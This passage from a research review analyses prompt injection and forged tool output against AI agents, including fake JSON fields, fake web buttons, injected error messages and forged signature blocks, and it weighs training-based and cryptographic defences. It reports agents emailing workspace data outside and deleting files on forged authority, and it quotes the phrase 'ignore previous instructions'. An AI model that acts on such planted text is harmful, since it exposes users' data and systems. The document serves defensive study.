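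Edelman and colleagues trace this mistake to the training data. In ordinary conversations, the special tokens, layout and writing style all indicate the same speaker. A model can identify the speaker almost perfectly from any one of them, so training does little to make it rely on the one cue that an attacker cannot fake. The model's choice of cue affects the result only when someone deliberately makes the cues conflict.

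Adding examples of such conflicts to the training data helps only to a limited extent. In a small artificial model, Edelman and colleagues found that training against imitations of content worked, but made the model increasingly vulnerable to imitations of structure. When they trained a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist imitated content, imitated structure still fooled it. A company that trains its models on known attacks could therefore see test scores improve while the models switch from one unreliable cue to another.

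### Fake records within a tool result

Even a model that followed the special-token rule perfectly would have to read the delimiters inside a tool result to tell the maintainer's name from the stranger's text. Choi and colleagues tested this with their 157 cases. The table gives the share of attacks, with no defence in place, in which each model returned the attacker's data.

| Model | JSON records | Web page summaries |
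|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The web results probably rest on few cases, since each figure is a multiple of one fifteenth, but the gap between the two formats is informative. The JSON records were escaped, so a parser would have read them correctly despite the attack. Web agents do not escape anything when they summarize a page, so the attacker could use the same brackets and tags as the real elements. A strict parser given that summary would also have parsed the fake button as a real one. The web attack is therefore mostly a case of identical text. The only clue left was that two elements had the same number, and a model that noticed this would still have to guess which was real.

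Other inexact delimiters worked besides dollar signs. On JSON, GPT-5.2 accepted 35.8 percent of forgeries with parentheses in place of braces and 43.3 percent with curly quotation marks, slightly more than with escaped ones. The exact characters mattered more on web pages, where the success rate fell from 100 percent with the genuine delimiters to between 20 and 53.3 percent with substitutes. So models treat a wrong delimiter as weaker evidence of a boundary than a correct one, whereas a parser would treat it as no evidence.

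In the JSON cases, the overall shape of the forgery mattered more than any single character. Fake fields that did not form a complete record succeeded far less often than those that did. A model seems to respond to whether a passage looks like a record overall, so an attacker can fool it without producing a valid record.

### Error messages

Some kinds of tool result may also make a model more likely to act. In *VATS*, Patel and Pai (2026) put the same malicious instruction in a successful search result and in an error message from the search tool. The instruction told the agent to email data from the user's workspace to an outsider. Averaged over Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder, the attack worked 16.7 percent of the time in the search result and 50 percent of the time in the error message. When they varied the wording and layout of the error, they found versions that worked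 on all four models.

The threefold increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares three successful results with only one error message. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 followed the error message but none of the successful results, which supports the hypothesis. GPT-5.5 followed none of the four. Qwen3-Coder followed two of the successful results but not the error message, the opposite of what Patel and Pai predicted. The versions that reached 100 percent came from a search for whatever worked, so they show what a persistent attacker can achieve, not how well a typical error message works.

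The evidence that position matters is more convincing. Moving the instruction to the middle of the message, between the explanation of the error and some harmless text, was the only first-round change that worked on every model. This makes sense, because genuine error messages often include the next step to try, as Tenet's fake Sentry reports did. Patel and Pai suggest that errors switch models into a "corrective reasoning mode", but they call its existence speculative, and they didn't examine the models' internals.

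The same messages failed completely against Gemini CLI and Codex, which flagged them as attempts to steal data. Both products had instruction files and approval rules that the bare models lacked. They also had another way to search the code, so they could continue without the failed tool and had less reason to follow its advice.

### False results that imitate nothing

An agent can read every tag and delimiter correctly and still go wrong because a tool returns something false. Experiments with false tool results help show whether an agent mistook the source of the content or simply trusted what the tool returned.

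*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents used ten retrieved passages to judge whether claims were true. The researchers replaced some of the passages with false ones. Agents gave wrong verdicts 7.9 percent of the time with no false passages, 40.2 percent with one, 55.8 percent with three and 57.9 percent with five. These figures exclude cases in which the agent declined to give a verdict.

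The style of the false passages also mattered. Plain prose like a news agency's misled the agents 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent for formal prose full of citations and 36.9 percent for vague rumour. Forgeries apparently worked best when they sounded unremarkable, as most program output does. In further runs, Zhan and colleagues planted fake papers that cited one another in a loop. GPT-4o entered the loop in 94.6 percent of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3 percent. All five models in the study date from 2024, and current ones probably do better on both tests.

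*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a more reassuring result. The researchers took runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question that needed several searches, replaced one important search result with a faulty one, and let the agent continue with tools that worked correctly. They did this in 3,175 runs, and the agents still reached the right answer in 87.5 percent of the runs the researchers judged. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 percent of cases, while Llama 3.3 70B recovered in 71 to 78 percent. Agents often noticed when a result was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually failed to notice one that was wrong but well written. In 54.8 percent of the judged runs, they got the right answer without acknowledging the error.

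The two studies differ in what other evidence the agents had. Zhan and colleagues' agents had no independent source to check against, and in the worst condition half of their passages were false. The ICML agents received one bad result and could then search again with working tools. They had also answered the same questions correctly before, and may have known some of the answers from training. *ToolGate* (2026) reports an intermediate case, in which agents could see an image themselves but a tool described it wrongly. The agents had been right in 309 cases before the tool call, and the wrong output changed their answer to a wrong one in 43 of them (13.9 percent).

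Agents do not accept tool results blindly, and they often recover from false ones when they have other evidence. They are much less likely to recover from a forged error report, because the model has no memory of what happened on a customer's server last night and there may be no second record to search. Recovering a few steps later is also soon enough to correct an answer to a question, but not to undo a malicious command the agent has already run.

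### What the model's activations retain

Even when models confuse sources, their activations still contain information about the true source. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, trained probes on four open models to tell whether text was marked as a system prompt, a user message, a retrieved document or a stored memory. The probes were right 97.5 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

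This could mean that the models represent where text comes from but don't use that information, or only that a probe can detect formatting. Leong's checks support the second explanation. The probe's accuracy was already close to its maximum at the first layer, before the model had processed the text much, and it fell to chance when Leong removed the delimiters and role markers. The probe also told nonsense labels apart as easily as meaningful ones.

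Leong then ran a stricter test, with a plan fixed in advance, that compared instructions attributed to the user with instructions attributed to a retrieved document, while controlling for role markers, quotation marks and position. The probes still scored 95 percent or more. But they also perfectly separated two phrasings of the same source, "I am instructing you" and "I hereby order", and they did no better than chance when trained on first-person wording and tested on third-person wording, or the reverse. A safeguard in the plan stopped the analysis because the probes were too accurate at the earliest layer. Leong concludes that the probes may have been detecting the wording of the attribution, and that the test cannot show whether the models also represent the source more abstractly.

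*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) used probes to distinguish instructions from data, such as a request to summarize a note from a sum written in the note. It reversed the link between role and format in the test examples, so that a probe that had learned to look for quotation marks would fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored about 0.92, and a classifier given only the formatting scored 0.508. This is fairly good evidence that models represent more than formatting, including whether a sentence is something to do or something to read. It is less relevant to a forged maintainer's name, because the name is data whether it is genuine or forged.

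This is consistent with the role probes of Ye and colleagues, which also began by detecting tags in neutral text. A probe can easily detect a tag's effect in neutral text, but that effect can still be too weak to matter when the style suggests a different role. Ye and colleagues saw roughly this pattern when they tracked the scores through the layers of their four models, where tags shifted the score a little and style shifted it a lot.

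A model can also represent information well before that information affects its decision. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe on the early layers of Qwen3-4B, a small model, could detect whether a message contained an attack, but interventions on activations before layer 19 rarely changed the model's decision to comply. The attacks came from the user, not a tool, so the result applies to forged program output only by analogy.

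In Leong's experiments, models that deleted files after reading a fabricated claim of authority had usually found nothing wrong. The first version of Leong's paper had suggested otherwise, reporting that GPT-4.1-mini seemed to detect the fabrication in 98.7 percent of trials and deleted files in 99.3 percent. Leong withdrew this interpretation in October 2026. The detection score came from a keyword search, which counted even a sentence denying any sign of fabrication as a detection. When Leong repeated the experiment and had two other models judge the full responses, they agreed on a detection in none of the 150 trials, and the model deleted the files in all of them. In a second run with ten models, both judges recognized a stated suspicion in only 25 of the 509 deletions that followed an instruction to examine the record.

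An attacker may not need to fool an agent about the source of a message if the agent's instructions are loose and the request comes with a plausible reason. In a further control, Leong replaced the forged record with a casual request from a colleague, who claimed no authority and mentioned that the directory held old scratch files. Each of the ten models deleted the files in at least 71 of 150 trials, and six did so more often than for the forged record. The system prompt in this test did not forbid deletion, and under a stricter one the models rarely complied. The coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked were more careful, and the attack on them depended on the forged maintainer's name.

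## The case for teaching models to recognise sources

In ordinary conversations, models usually identify correctly who is speaking. Supporters of training argue that this skill fails under attack because developers haven't trained models enough for those conditions. They propose training models on conversations in which cues about the speaker conflict, and marking more clearly where each piece of text comes from. If that made the skill reliable, developers wouldn't have to rebuild the rest of the agent.

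OpenAI has worked on this approach since 2024, and a group at UC Berkeley and Meta has developed a version for open models. According to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), forbidden answers, leaked secrets and prompt injection share a root cause: the model may follow the wrong instruction. If so, one improvement to the model helps with all three in every product that uses it. The training also doesn't make the model more expensive to run.

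Another argument for teaching models is that they can consider whether a direction in a tool result helps with the user's task. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a web page that invites readers to click for a basketball score. If the user wants the score, the agent should click, but code that blocked every direction in a tool result would stop it from doing so.

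### Ranking instructions by source

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. To fix this, they proposed ranking system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. They call a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it serves the same goal as the instructions above it, and misaligned if it opposes them or is unrelated to them. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones.

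To teach a model when to obey, researchers took a request, for example one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into parts and put the parts in messages of different rank. The model learned to give the reply it would have given to the whole request. To teach it when to ignore an instruction, they trained it to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked message.

Wallace and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that every instruction in a tool result is misaligned. They trained one model to write injections into search results, rewarding it whenever it confused a second model. The second model then learned to answer as though the injections were not there. This assumption left out the judgement in the basketball example, and they list it as something to refine.

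Training GPT-3.5 Turbo with the method raised its robustness by as much as 63 percent on the main tests and by as much as 34 percent on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Training worked much better than a system message that only explained the ranking. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests in two tests where those requests were written to look like attacks.

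OpenAI put the hierarchy into GPT-4o mini in July 2024, and early outside tests gave different results. Willison (2024) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found little effect on common injections and had concluded that "system instructions are still not a security boundary". The Berkeley and Meta group found that a standard "ignore previous instructions" attack in a tool result worked only 1 percent of the time. This does not contradict Rehberger's finding, because one fixed attack is an easy test.

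### OpenAI's later training

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's later work, which adds a rank for the developer between the system and the user. They define the correct behaviour exactly. Start with the set $R$ of all possible replies and go through the roles in order, from the system down. If $A$ is the set of replies that satisfy the current role's instructions, then

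$$R_{\text{new}} = R \cap A, \quad \text{unless } R \cap A \text{ is empty, when } R_{\text{new}} = R$$

In other words, the model keeps only the replies that are in both sets. If there are none, it ignores that role's instructions.

Suppose the system message specifies JSON, the user asks for Spanish, and a web page contains an instruction to write plain prose. The model follows both the system message and the user by replying in JSON with Spanish text, but JSON isn't plain prose, so it ignores the web page's instruction.

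The rule is weaker than it looks because it allows any instruction compatible with the ones above it. If a web page contains an instruction to send an extra email, and neither the user nor the system message has ruled that out, the rule as written allows it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by counting unrelated instructions as misaligned. A developer who relies on the later rule needs a system message that forbids dangerous extra actions.

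Guo and colleagues identify three ways this kind of training goes wrong. A model may fail a task because the task is hard, not because it misjudged the ranking. If a second model grades the answers, the first can learn to exploit its mistakes. And a model can score well by refusing everything. They therefore chose simple tasks that a short Python program can grade, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret. They also added harmless requests that resemble attacks, and counted refusing them as a failure.

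During training, an attacking model sees the higher-ranked instruction and writes a message meant to make the defending model break it. It tries the message on the current version of the defender, sees the grade, then revises and retries until it reaches its limit. The defender is then trained on the final message and rewarded for replies that obey the higher-ranked instruction. The attacker is not trained, but its attacks become harder to resist because they have to work on an improving defender.

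Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-mini in this way. In the table, a higher score is better in every row.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

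Without the harmless lookalikes, robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7 percent, but the model's score for helpfulness on safety-related requests was 61.3 percent instead of 77.3.

The perfect score on the internal test comes from a fixed set of attacks, such as attempts to make an agent send malicious emails. It shows that the set is now too easy for the model, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle attacks written later. Both prompt injection tests also measure whether the model carries out a planted instruction, so they would miss a model that ignored every such instruction but believed a forged author's name. Another test came closer to forgery by putting a fake system message inside a lower-ranked message. The model improved on that test too, although its training had not included this attack.

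Other researchers have extended the method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines five priority levels and treats violations at the top as more serious. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each to produce the right and wrong replies without human labelling.

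The better a model learns to trust text by its role, the more harm a wrong role tag can do. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) makes this point about the software around the model. If that software copies part of a web page into the system prompt, a well-trained model will give the page's author more influence than a badly trained one would. Even with good training, then, the software still has to apply the tags correctly.

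### Teaching models to ignore instructions in data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), from the Berkeley and Meta group, uses a simpler division, between instructions and data. The developer supplies the two separately, and ordinary code called the front end joins them with reserved tokens. Before joining them, the front end deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, repeating the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one token can bring together the two halves of another.

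The model then has to learn what the reserved tokens mean. Chen and colleagues took a standard set of training examples, each with an instruction, some data and a good reply, and left half unchanged. They added an instruction from another example to the data in a quarter of the examples. In the last quarter, they added a fake reply and then a new instruction to the data, set off with invented delimiters, so that the first task appeared to be finished. In every case, the model learned to give the good reply to the original instruction.

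The tests used two small models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Before the change, a fake reply that copied the real delimiters worked 96 percent of the time on both models. Afterwards it never worked. More importantly, the success rate of near copies, with a typo or a missing hash mark, fell from as high as 96 percent to 1 percent. Training had taught two small models to disregard inexact delimiters at the boundary between instructions and data, while GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, failed to do the same at the boundaries between fields. This contrast is some of the best evidence that models can learn the skill.

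Attacks tailored to the model succeeded much more often. In Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attacker who has the model's weights calculates which changes to a string of characters make the model more likely to comply, and keeps changing the string until the model complies. GCG still succeeded 58 percent of the time on the trained Llama and 56 percent on the trained Mistral.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blamed the training objective. StruQ makes the good reply more likely by minimising

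$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the input with the injection and $y_w$ is the good reply. But a model can produce an enormous number of replies, and making one of them more likely does little to suppress any other one, including $y_l$, the reply that the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore shows the model both replies and trains it to prefer the first. The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of it from before. For any reply $y$, the gain is

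$$g(y) = \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities that the two versions give that reply. Training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big)$$

This quantity, called the loss, falls as the good reply becomes more likely relative to the bad one. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the new model must stay to the frozen copy. The method is direct preference optimisation, a standard technique that companies also use to train models on human preferences. Here nobody has to collect preferences, because the bad reply is the correct answer to the injected question.

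On newer versions of the same two model families, the strongest attack succeeded 1 and 8 percent of the time against SecAlign, compared with 27 and 45 percent against StruQ. Even *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper about breaking such defences, describes SecAlign as robust to almost all injections from GCG.

### What the training broke

Those tests used short, single requests. Some of the same researchers also tried SecAlign on a larger model doing agents' work. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated office, before SecAlign training and 6.2 percent after it.

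This happened because every training example put its injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, rather than any instruction found in the data. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the model responded to it with an empty message.

Chen and colleagues moved half of the plain injections from the end of the data to the beginning. They also switched to using the model's own earlier replies as the examples of good and bad answers, so that training would not push it to imitate another model's style.

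| Llama 3.3 70B | Untrained | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Web navigation tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| GCG attacks that succeeded | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0 percent on AgentDojo is less impressive than it looks, since an agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack. Llama's rise to 84.5 percent of tasks completed is also unusual. The same training lowered that figure by one to two points on three other models, and Chen and colleagues do not know why Llama improved. The training therefore probably lowers task completion by a point or two, and it takes seven hours on eight large processors.

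The most worrying result is in the last row, where GCG succeeded against SecAlign on the 70B model more than half the time, far more often than in the original tests on smaller models. GCG needs the model's weights, which an attacker on a closed model normally lacks. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so its users have more reason to worry about this result.

### Marking every token

A reserved token marks only the start of a passage, and the model has to keep track of it through the whole passage. Another approach marks every token with its source. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The software can change that list according to the token's source, so the model receives different numbers for the same word in an instruction and in a tool result. An attacker cannot imitate this change with any text, because the software applies it to the embeddings.

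*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) does this by addition. The software gives each token a number $h$ from 0 to 3 for its rank, and the model learns one extra embedding for each rank. For the $m$-th token $x_m$, the model then reads

$$e_m = E^{\text{Tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{Seg}}[h_m]$$

where the first term is the word's usual embedding and the second depends only on its source. The model learns the second set of embeddings during ordinary training on instructions.

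*ASIDE* (2025) uses rotation instead and recognises only two sources, instructions and data. It turns the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. In two dimensions, this sends the point $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$, which is at right angles to where it started:

$$(a, b) \cdot (-b, a) = -ab + ab = 0$$

The rotation does not change the lengths of embeddings or the angles between them. Two data words with similar meanings therefore stay close to each other, although both move away from their counterparts in instructions. In a test of eight angles, the open model Qwen3-8B separated instructions from data best at 90 degrees, scoring 71.4 percent, and less well at smaller and larger angles.

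That score leaves many failures. A distinct embedding makes the source easy to detect, but the model still has to learn to act on that information. Both methods require retraining the model, which most companies that build agents on closed models cannot do.

Both methods could in principle handle data forgery. *ASIDE* lets whoever deploys the model decide which text counts as data, and gives the example of an email service that labels its emails. If the software labelled each field separately, it could rotate the embeddings of the bug comment's body and leave those of GitHub's author field unchanged. The maintainer's name in the body would then have a different embedding from the same name in the author field, so the model would no longer have to work out the boundary from quotation marks.

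### Marks that the model can read

Companies that cannot retrain a model can still change the text it reads. Hines and colleagues proposed a family of such changes in 2024 under the name spotlighting, all of which make outside text look different from everything else. Here is how three versions would treat part of the bug comment:

```
Delimiting:     <<Same crash here>>
Interleaving:   Same^crash^here
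Encoding:       U2FtZSBjcmFzaCBoZXJl
```

The system prompt describes the mark and instructs the model not to follow instructions in marked text. Delimiting marks only the start and end of the text, so an attacker who knows the mark can forge the ending. Interleaving puts a character between all the words, so there is no single ending to forge. Encoding goes furthest, because the whole passage stops looking like language and contains no usable quotation marks or braces. The example uses base64, a common way of writing any data with letters and digits.

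A model has to decode encoded text before it can use it, and small models may not be able to. In the StruQ tests, an attack that worked 96 percent of the time in plain text never worked in base64, even on models without the StruQ training, most likely because models of that size could not read base64. If so, they could not have read a genuine bug report in base64 either.

Spotlighting can help against data forgery if the software marks only the body fields, because a forged maintainer's name then has carets around it and the real one does not. If the software marks the whole tool result, both names get the same mark. The software can mark only the body fields in GitHub's records, since it receives the fields separately, but it cannot do this for a block of text that arrives with no fields.

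### Nonces and deleted delimiters

A nonce is a random value that the software generates at run time. Choi and colleagues added a six-character nonce to every field name in their JSON test cases, so that "name" became something like "name_f7x9k2", and told the model to trust only fields with the right ending. In the web page summaries, they replaced the element numbers with nonces, as ChatGPT Atlas does. If each of the six characters is a lower-case letter or a digit, there are $36^6$ possible values, or about 2.2 billion, so an attacker who has to write the forgery in advance has almost no chance of guessing the right one.

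The JSON forgeries succeeded in 31 to 43 percent of attempts on the six models without nonces, and in 0 to 3 percent with them. Four of the models answered ordinary questions about as well as before, but Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by seven points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by five.

The rate on JSON stayed between 0 and 3 percent even when the researchers gave the attacker the correct nonce, so secrecy cannot explain this result. The extra instruction or the unfamiliar field names may have made the models more sensitive to the record's structure. If so, part of the benefit came from a change in how the models processed the record, and newer models might respond differently.

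On web pages, by contrast, everything depended on secrecy. The table gives the share of forged buttons that each model accepted.

| Model | No defence | Nonce unknown | Nonce guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 0% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3% | 0% | 100% |

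For four of the models, a forgery with the correct nonce worked better than the same forgery had worked with no defence. There were few web cases, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the direction makes sense because a forgery looks more genuine when it has the nonce that marks genuine elements. The software should therefore choose new nonces for every page it reads, and the agent should never repeat them where an attacker could see them.

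Nonces also need field names or element numbers to attach to, so they suit JSON and page summaries but not log files or plain-text discussions. They have performed worse in whole agents than on these single questions, for reasons discussed in the comparison of defences.

Choi and colleagues also tried deleting delimiters from outside text. Because models accept so many substitutes for a delimiter, the filter had to remove all kinds of quotation marks, brackets and similar characters. Forgeries then succeeded in 0 to 3 percent of attempts on JSON and 0 to 26.7 percent on web pages. But the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 10 to 17 points on JSON and 17 to 31 points on web pages. The filter also damaged web addresses and file paths, which contain the same characters. An agent that repairs software could hardly work with such a filter, since most code is full of brackets and quotation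 marks.

### Whether models learn sources or memorise attacks

Critics of training argue that models may score well on tests by remembering known attacks. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist a web page that tells it to send a file of secrets to a stranger. It may recognise that the words came from a tool, in which case it should resist any wording, or it may recognise that requests for secrets are a common attack, in which case a new attack will get through. They think current defences mostly depend on recognising common attacks.

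Ye and colleagues draw their main evidence from adaptive tests, in which the attacker studies the defence and keeps revising the attack. Nasr and colleagues ran such tests in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). By Ye and colleagues' summary, human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time against models that had scored almost perfectly on standard tests. If those models tracked the source of text, rewording an attack should not make it succeed.

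The IH-Challenge paper, which Nasr also co-wrote, offers a partial reply. OpenAI recruited 127 people to attack GPT-5-mini before and after training. They could revise their attacks as often as they liked, and those who succeeded against a given combination of model and task split a bounty, usually $510.

| Model | Attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 33 | 36.2% |
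| After training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% |

The monitor is a second copy of the trained model that checks each reply for violations. The attackers tried harder against the trained model and still succeeded only a third as often, so memorising a fixed list of attacks cannot fully explain the improvement. But the tasks were of the same kinds as those in training, and the attackers were paid workers rather than specialists. An attacker on a public website can also make far more than 52 attempts.

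Guo and colleagues then trained another model to attack the finished one. The attacker's success rate started low and rose steadily during training. The monitor slowed this rise but did not prevent it. An attacker with enough computing power and access to the defending model could therefore make progress, as the GCG results on open models also suggest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

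Their experiments do offer some direct evidence that a model can learn more than a list of attacks. In one test, models had to rewrite sentences that were themselves commands. A model that follows every command will carry out the sentence instead of rewriting it, and one that has learned to avoid commands may refuse or leave it out. The trained Llama rewrote 78.9 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 19.8 percent for the untrained one. It had learned to treat a command as text, as a model must do when it reads a tool result.

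The same paper has a more troubling result for the large commercial models. On AgentDojo, where injections ask for harmful actions, attacks succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3 percent against Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, a test that hides an unrelated, harmless instruction in a piece of text, at least one of six versions of the attack succeeded in 52.6 percent of cases against GPT-5 and 74.6 percent against Gemini 3 Pro. The figure for the specially trained Llama was 4 percent.

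If the commercial models resisted injections because they recognised the source, they should have resisted the harmless ones too. Perhaps they recognise danger instead, as Ye and colleagues suspect. Their developers may also consider it acceptable to answer a harmless question in a document, in which case the SEP result reflects policy rather than failure. Either explanation suggests that the models are poorly protected against forged data, because a forged maintainer's name contains no instruction to refuse, and the command beside it can look like an ordinary repair.

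### Training on forged data

All the training methods above train models to distinguish instructions from data, or one rank of message from another, but the forged comment crosses neither boundary. This is the most likely reason GPT-5.2 resisted almost every instruction injection in the office tests but accepted about half of the data forgeries. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent's software already knows which parts of the input to trust, and they offer no protection to an agent that must work this out itself.

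Choi and colleagues, whose attacks exposed the gap, suggest that developers could close it by extending the same training to trusted and untrusted data. Existing training methods would suit this well. A developer could take thousands of genuine records, put a fake comment in the body of each and ask the model who recommended the fix. A parser would supply the correct answer, so grading would be as reliable as in IH-Challenge. For preference training, the good reply would name the real commenter and the bad reply would name the forged maintainer. StruQ's success with near copies of delimiters gives some reason to expect this to work.

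However, training may teach a model a shortcut instead of how to recognise sources. SecAlign learned a rule about position, and its developers noticed only when they tested it on a different kind of task. Edelman and colleagues saw a similar problem when models they trained against one kind of imitation remained vulnerable to another. A model trained on forged JSON comments might learn to distrust long comments, or comments that mention maintainers. Developers would have to test it on formats and attacks it had never seen, with people trying to fool it.

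Training also needs a correct answer. GitHub's fields provide one for the bug comment because they identify who wrote what, but the text of a forged Sentry report can be identical to that of a genuine one, which leaves no correct answer to train on.

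## The case for signing genuine messages

Training cannot help an agent tell a forged report from a genuine one when the two match word for word. Supporters of signing therefore propose adding a signature to genuine reports. An outsider who has seen a few examples can imitate a program's layout and vocabulary, but only someone with the program's key can compute a valid signature. If every genuine message carried a signature, and the agent's software refused every message without a valid one, it would refuse an outsider's forgeries however closely they imitated the program's output.

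A signature can distinguish a genuine message from a forgery with identical text. A forger who has to guess a 256-bit value succeeds about once in $2^{256}$ attempts, so a message with a valid signature almost certainly came from someone who holds the key.

A signature check also gives the same result whichever model reads the message and however often an attacker tries. Training the model lowers the success rate of forgeries, but a more persistent attacker may raise it again.

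### A signed log record

Take the log line about the failed backup. Suppose the backup program and the agent's software share a secret key $K$, and the program now writes a fuller record:

```
source:   backup-service
session:  run-58
number:   17
time:     02:14:07
text:     ERROR backup failed: disk full
mac:      (64 hexadecimal digits)
```

The program computes the last field, a message authentication code, from the key and all the other fields:

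$$\sigma = \text{HMAC}(K,\ \text{source} \,\|\, \text{session} \,\|\, \text{number} \,\|\, \text{time} \,\|\, \text{text})$$

HMAC is the standard way to build a MAC from a hash function, which turns any text into a short value that changes completely if one character of the text changes. For a hash function $H$ and a message $m$,

$$\text{HMAC}(K, m) = H\big((K \oplus \text{opad}) \,\|\, H((K \oplus \text{ipad}) \,\|\, m)\big)$$

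where $\oplus$ combines two strings bit by bit, and ipad and opad are fixed constants. The two layers matter for logs. If the program simply hashed the key followed by the message, using a common function such as SHA-256, someone who had seen one valid record could add text to the end of it and compute the right value for the longer record without knowing the key.

The symbol $\|$ means that the program joins the fields. The program must put each field's length before the field itself. Otherwise session "run-5" with number "81" and session "run-58" with number "1" would both become "run-581" and get the same MAC. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, specifies this precaution for AttestMCP, which adds MACs to an agent's tool calls.

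When the agent requests the log, its software fetches the records, recomputes each MAC and compares it with the one in the record. The software then passes only the records that match to the model.

| What arrives | What the software finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The record as the program wrote it | The MACs match and number 17 is new | Accept |
| The record with "disk full" changed to advice to run a script | The MACs differ | Refuse |
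| A second copy of the genuine record | The MACs match, but number 17 has already arrived | Refuse |
| A copy of the genuine record a week later | The MACs match, but session run-58 is over | Refuse |
| A perfect imitation of the old log line | There is no MAC | Refuse |

The third and fourth rows are replays. The MAC alone cannot catch them, because the program did write the text. The session identifier ties a record to one run of the program, and the number exposes repeats and gaps, so the software can also detect a deleted record. With a timestamp, the software can refuse anything older than, say, five minutes, so it doesn't have to store every number forever. This requires the two machines' clocks to agree, and the software must check records as they are collected, because an agent may not read them until hours later.

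A simpler method works for live requests. The agent's software sends a nonce with the request, and the service includes it in the signed reply, which proves that the reply is new. The Model Context Protocol already gives every request an ID, but this isn't enough. Its specification forbids a sender from reusing an ID only while the earlier request is still waiting for a response, so an old reply could match a later request.

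The shared key is a weakness when there are many readers. If ten agents read the backup log, a thief who steals $K$ from any of them can write records that the other nine will accept. A digital signature avoids this, since the readers hold only the public key. With either method, a valid record proves that the backup program wrote it but doesn't prove that the disk was full.

### Why code has to do the checking

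Valid and invalid signatures both look like strings of random characters, and a reader can't tell them apart without doing a long calculation over the whole message. A model can detect that a record has a signature, but a forger can easily supply a string that looks like one.

Peh (2025) tried a forgery of this kind in *Prompt Fencing*. The attacker's text closed the block that marked it as untrusted and opened a new "trusted" block with a source, a timestamp and a correctly formatted signature. The checking code rejected it because the signature did not match the content. In Peh's design, the model has no part in this check, and the code can remove the signatures before the model reads the text.

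A developer could instead give the model a tool for verifying signatures. But the model would decide when to use it, and the verdict would come back as more text. In the pull request attack, forged text led agents to treat the code as already fetched. A forger could similarly lead an agent to treat a signature as already verified. The software therefore has to check every record automatically.

The key must also stay out of the context, because anything there can end up in the model's output. Choi and colleagues got models in commercial products to reveal the separators those products used. An attacker who got a key this way could sign any forgery. AttestMCP keeps its key in the code that carries messages between the agent and its tools, where neither the model nor a tool server can read it.

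### What the proposals sign

A signature protects a message only from the moment of signing, so the protection it gives depends heavily on who signs. In several proposals, the agent's own software signs the text after it arrives.

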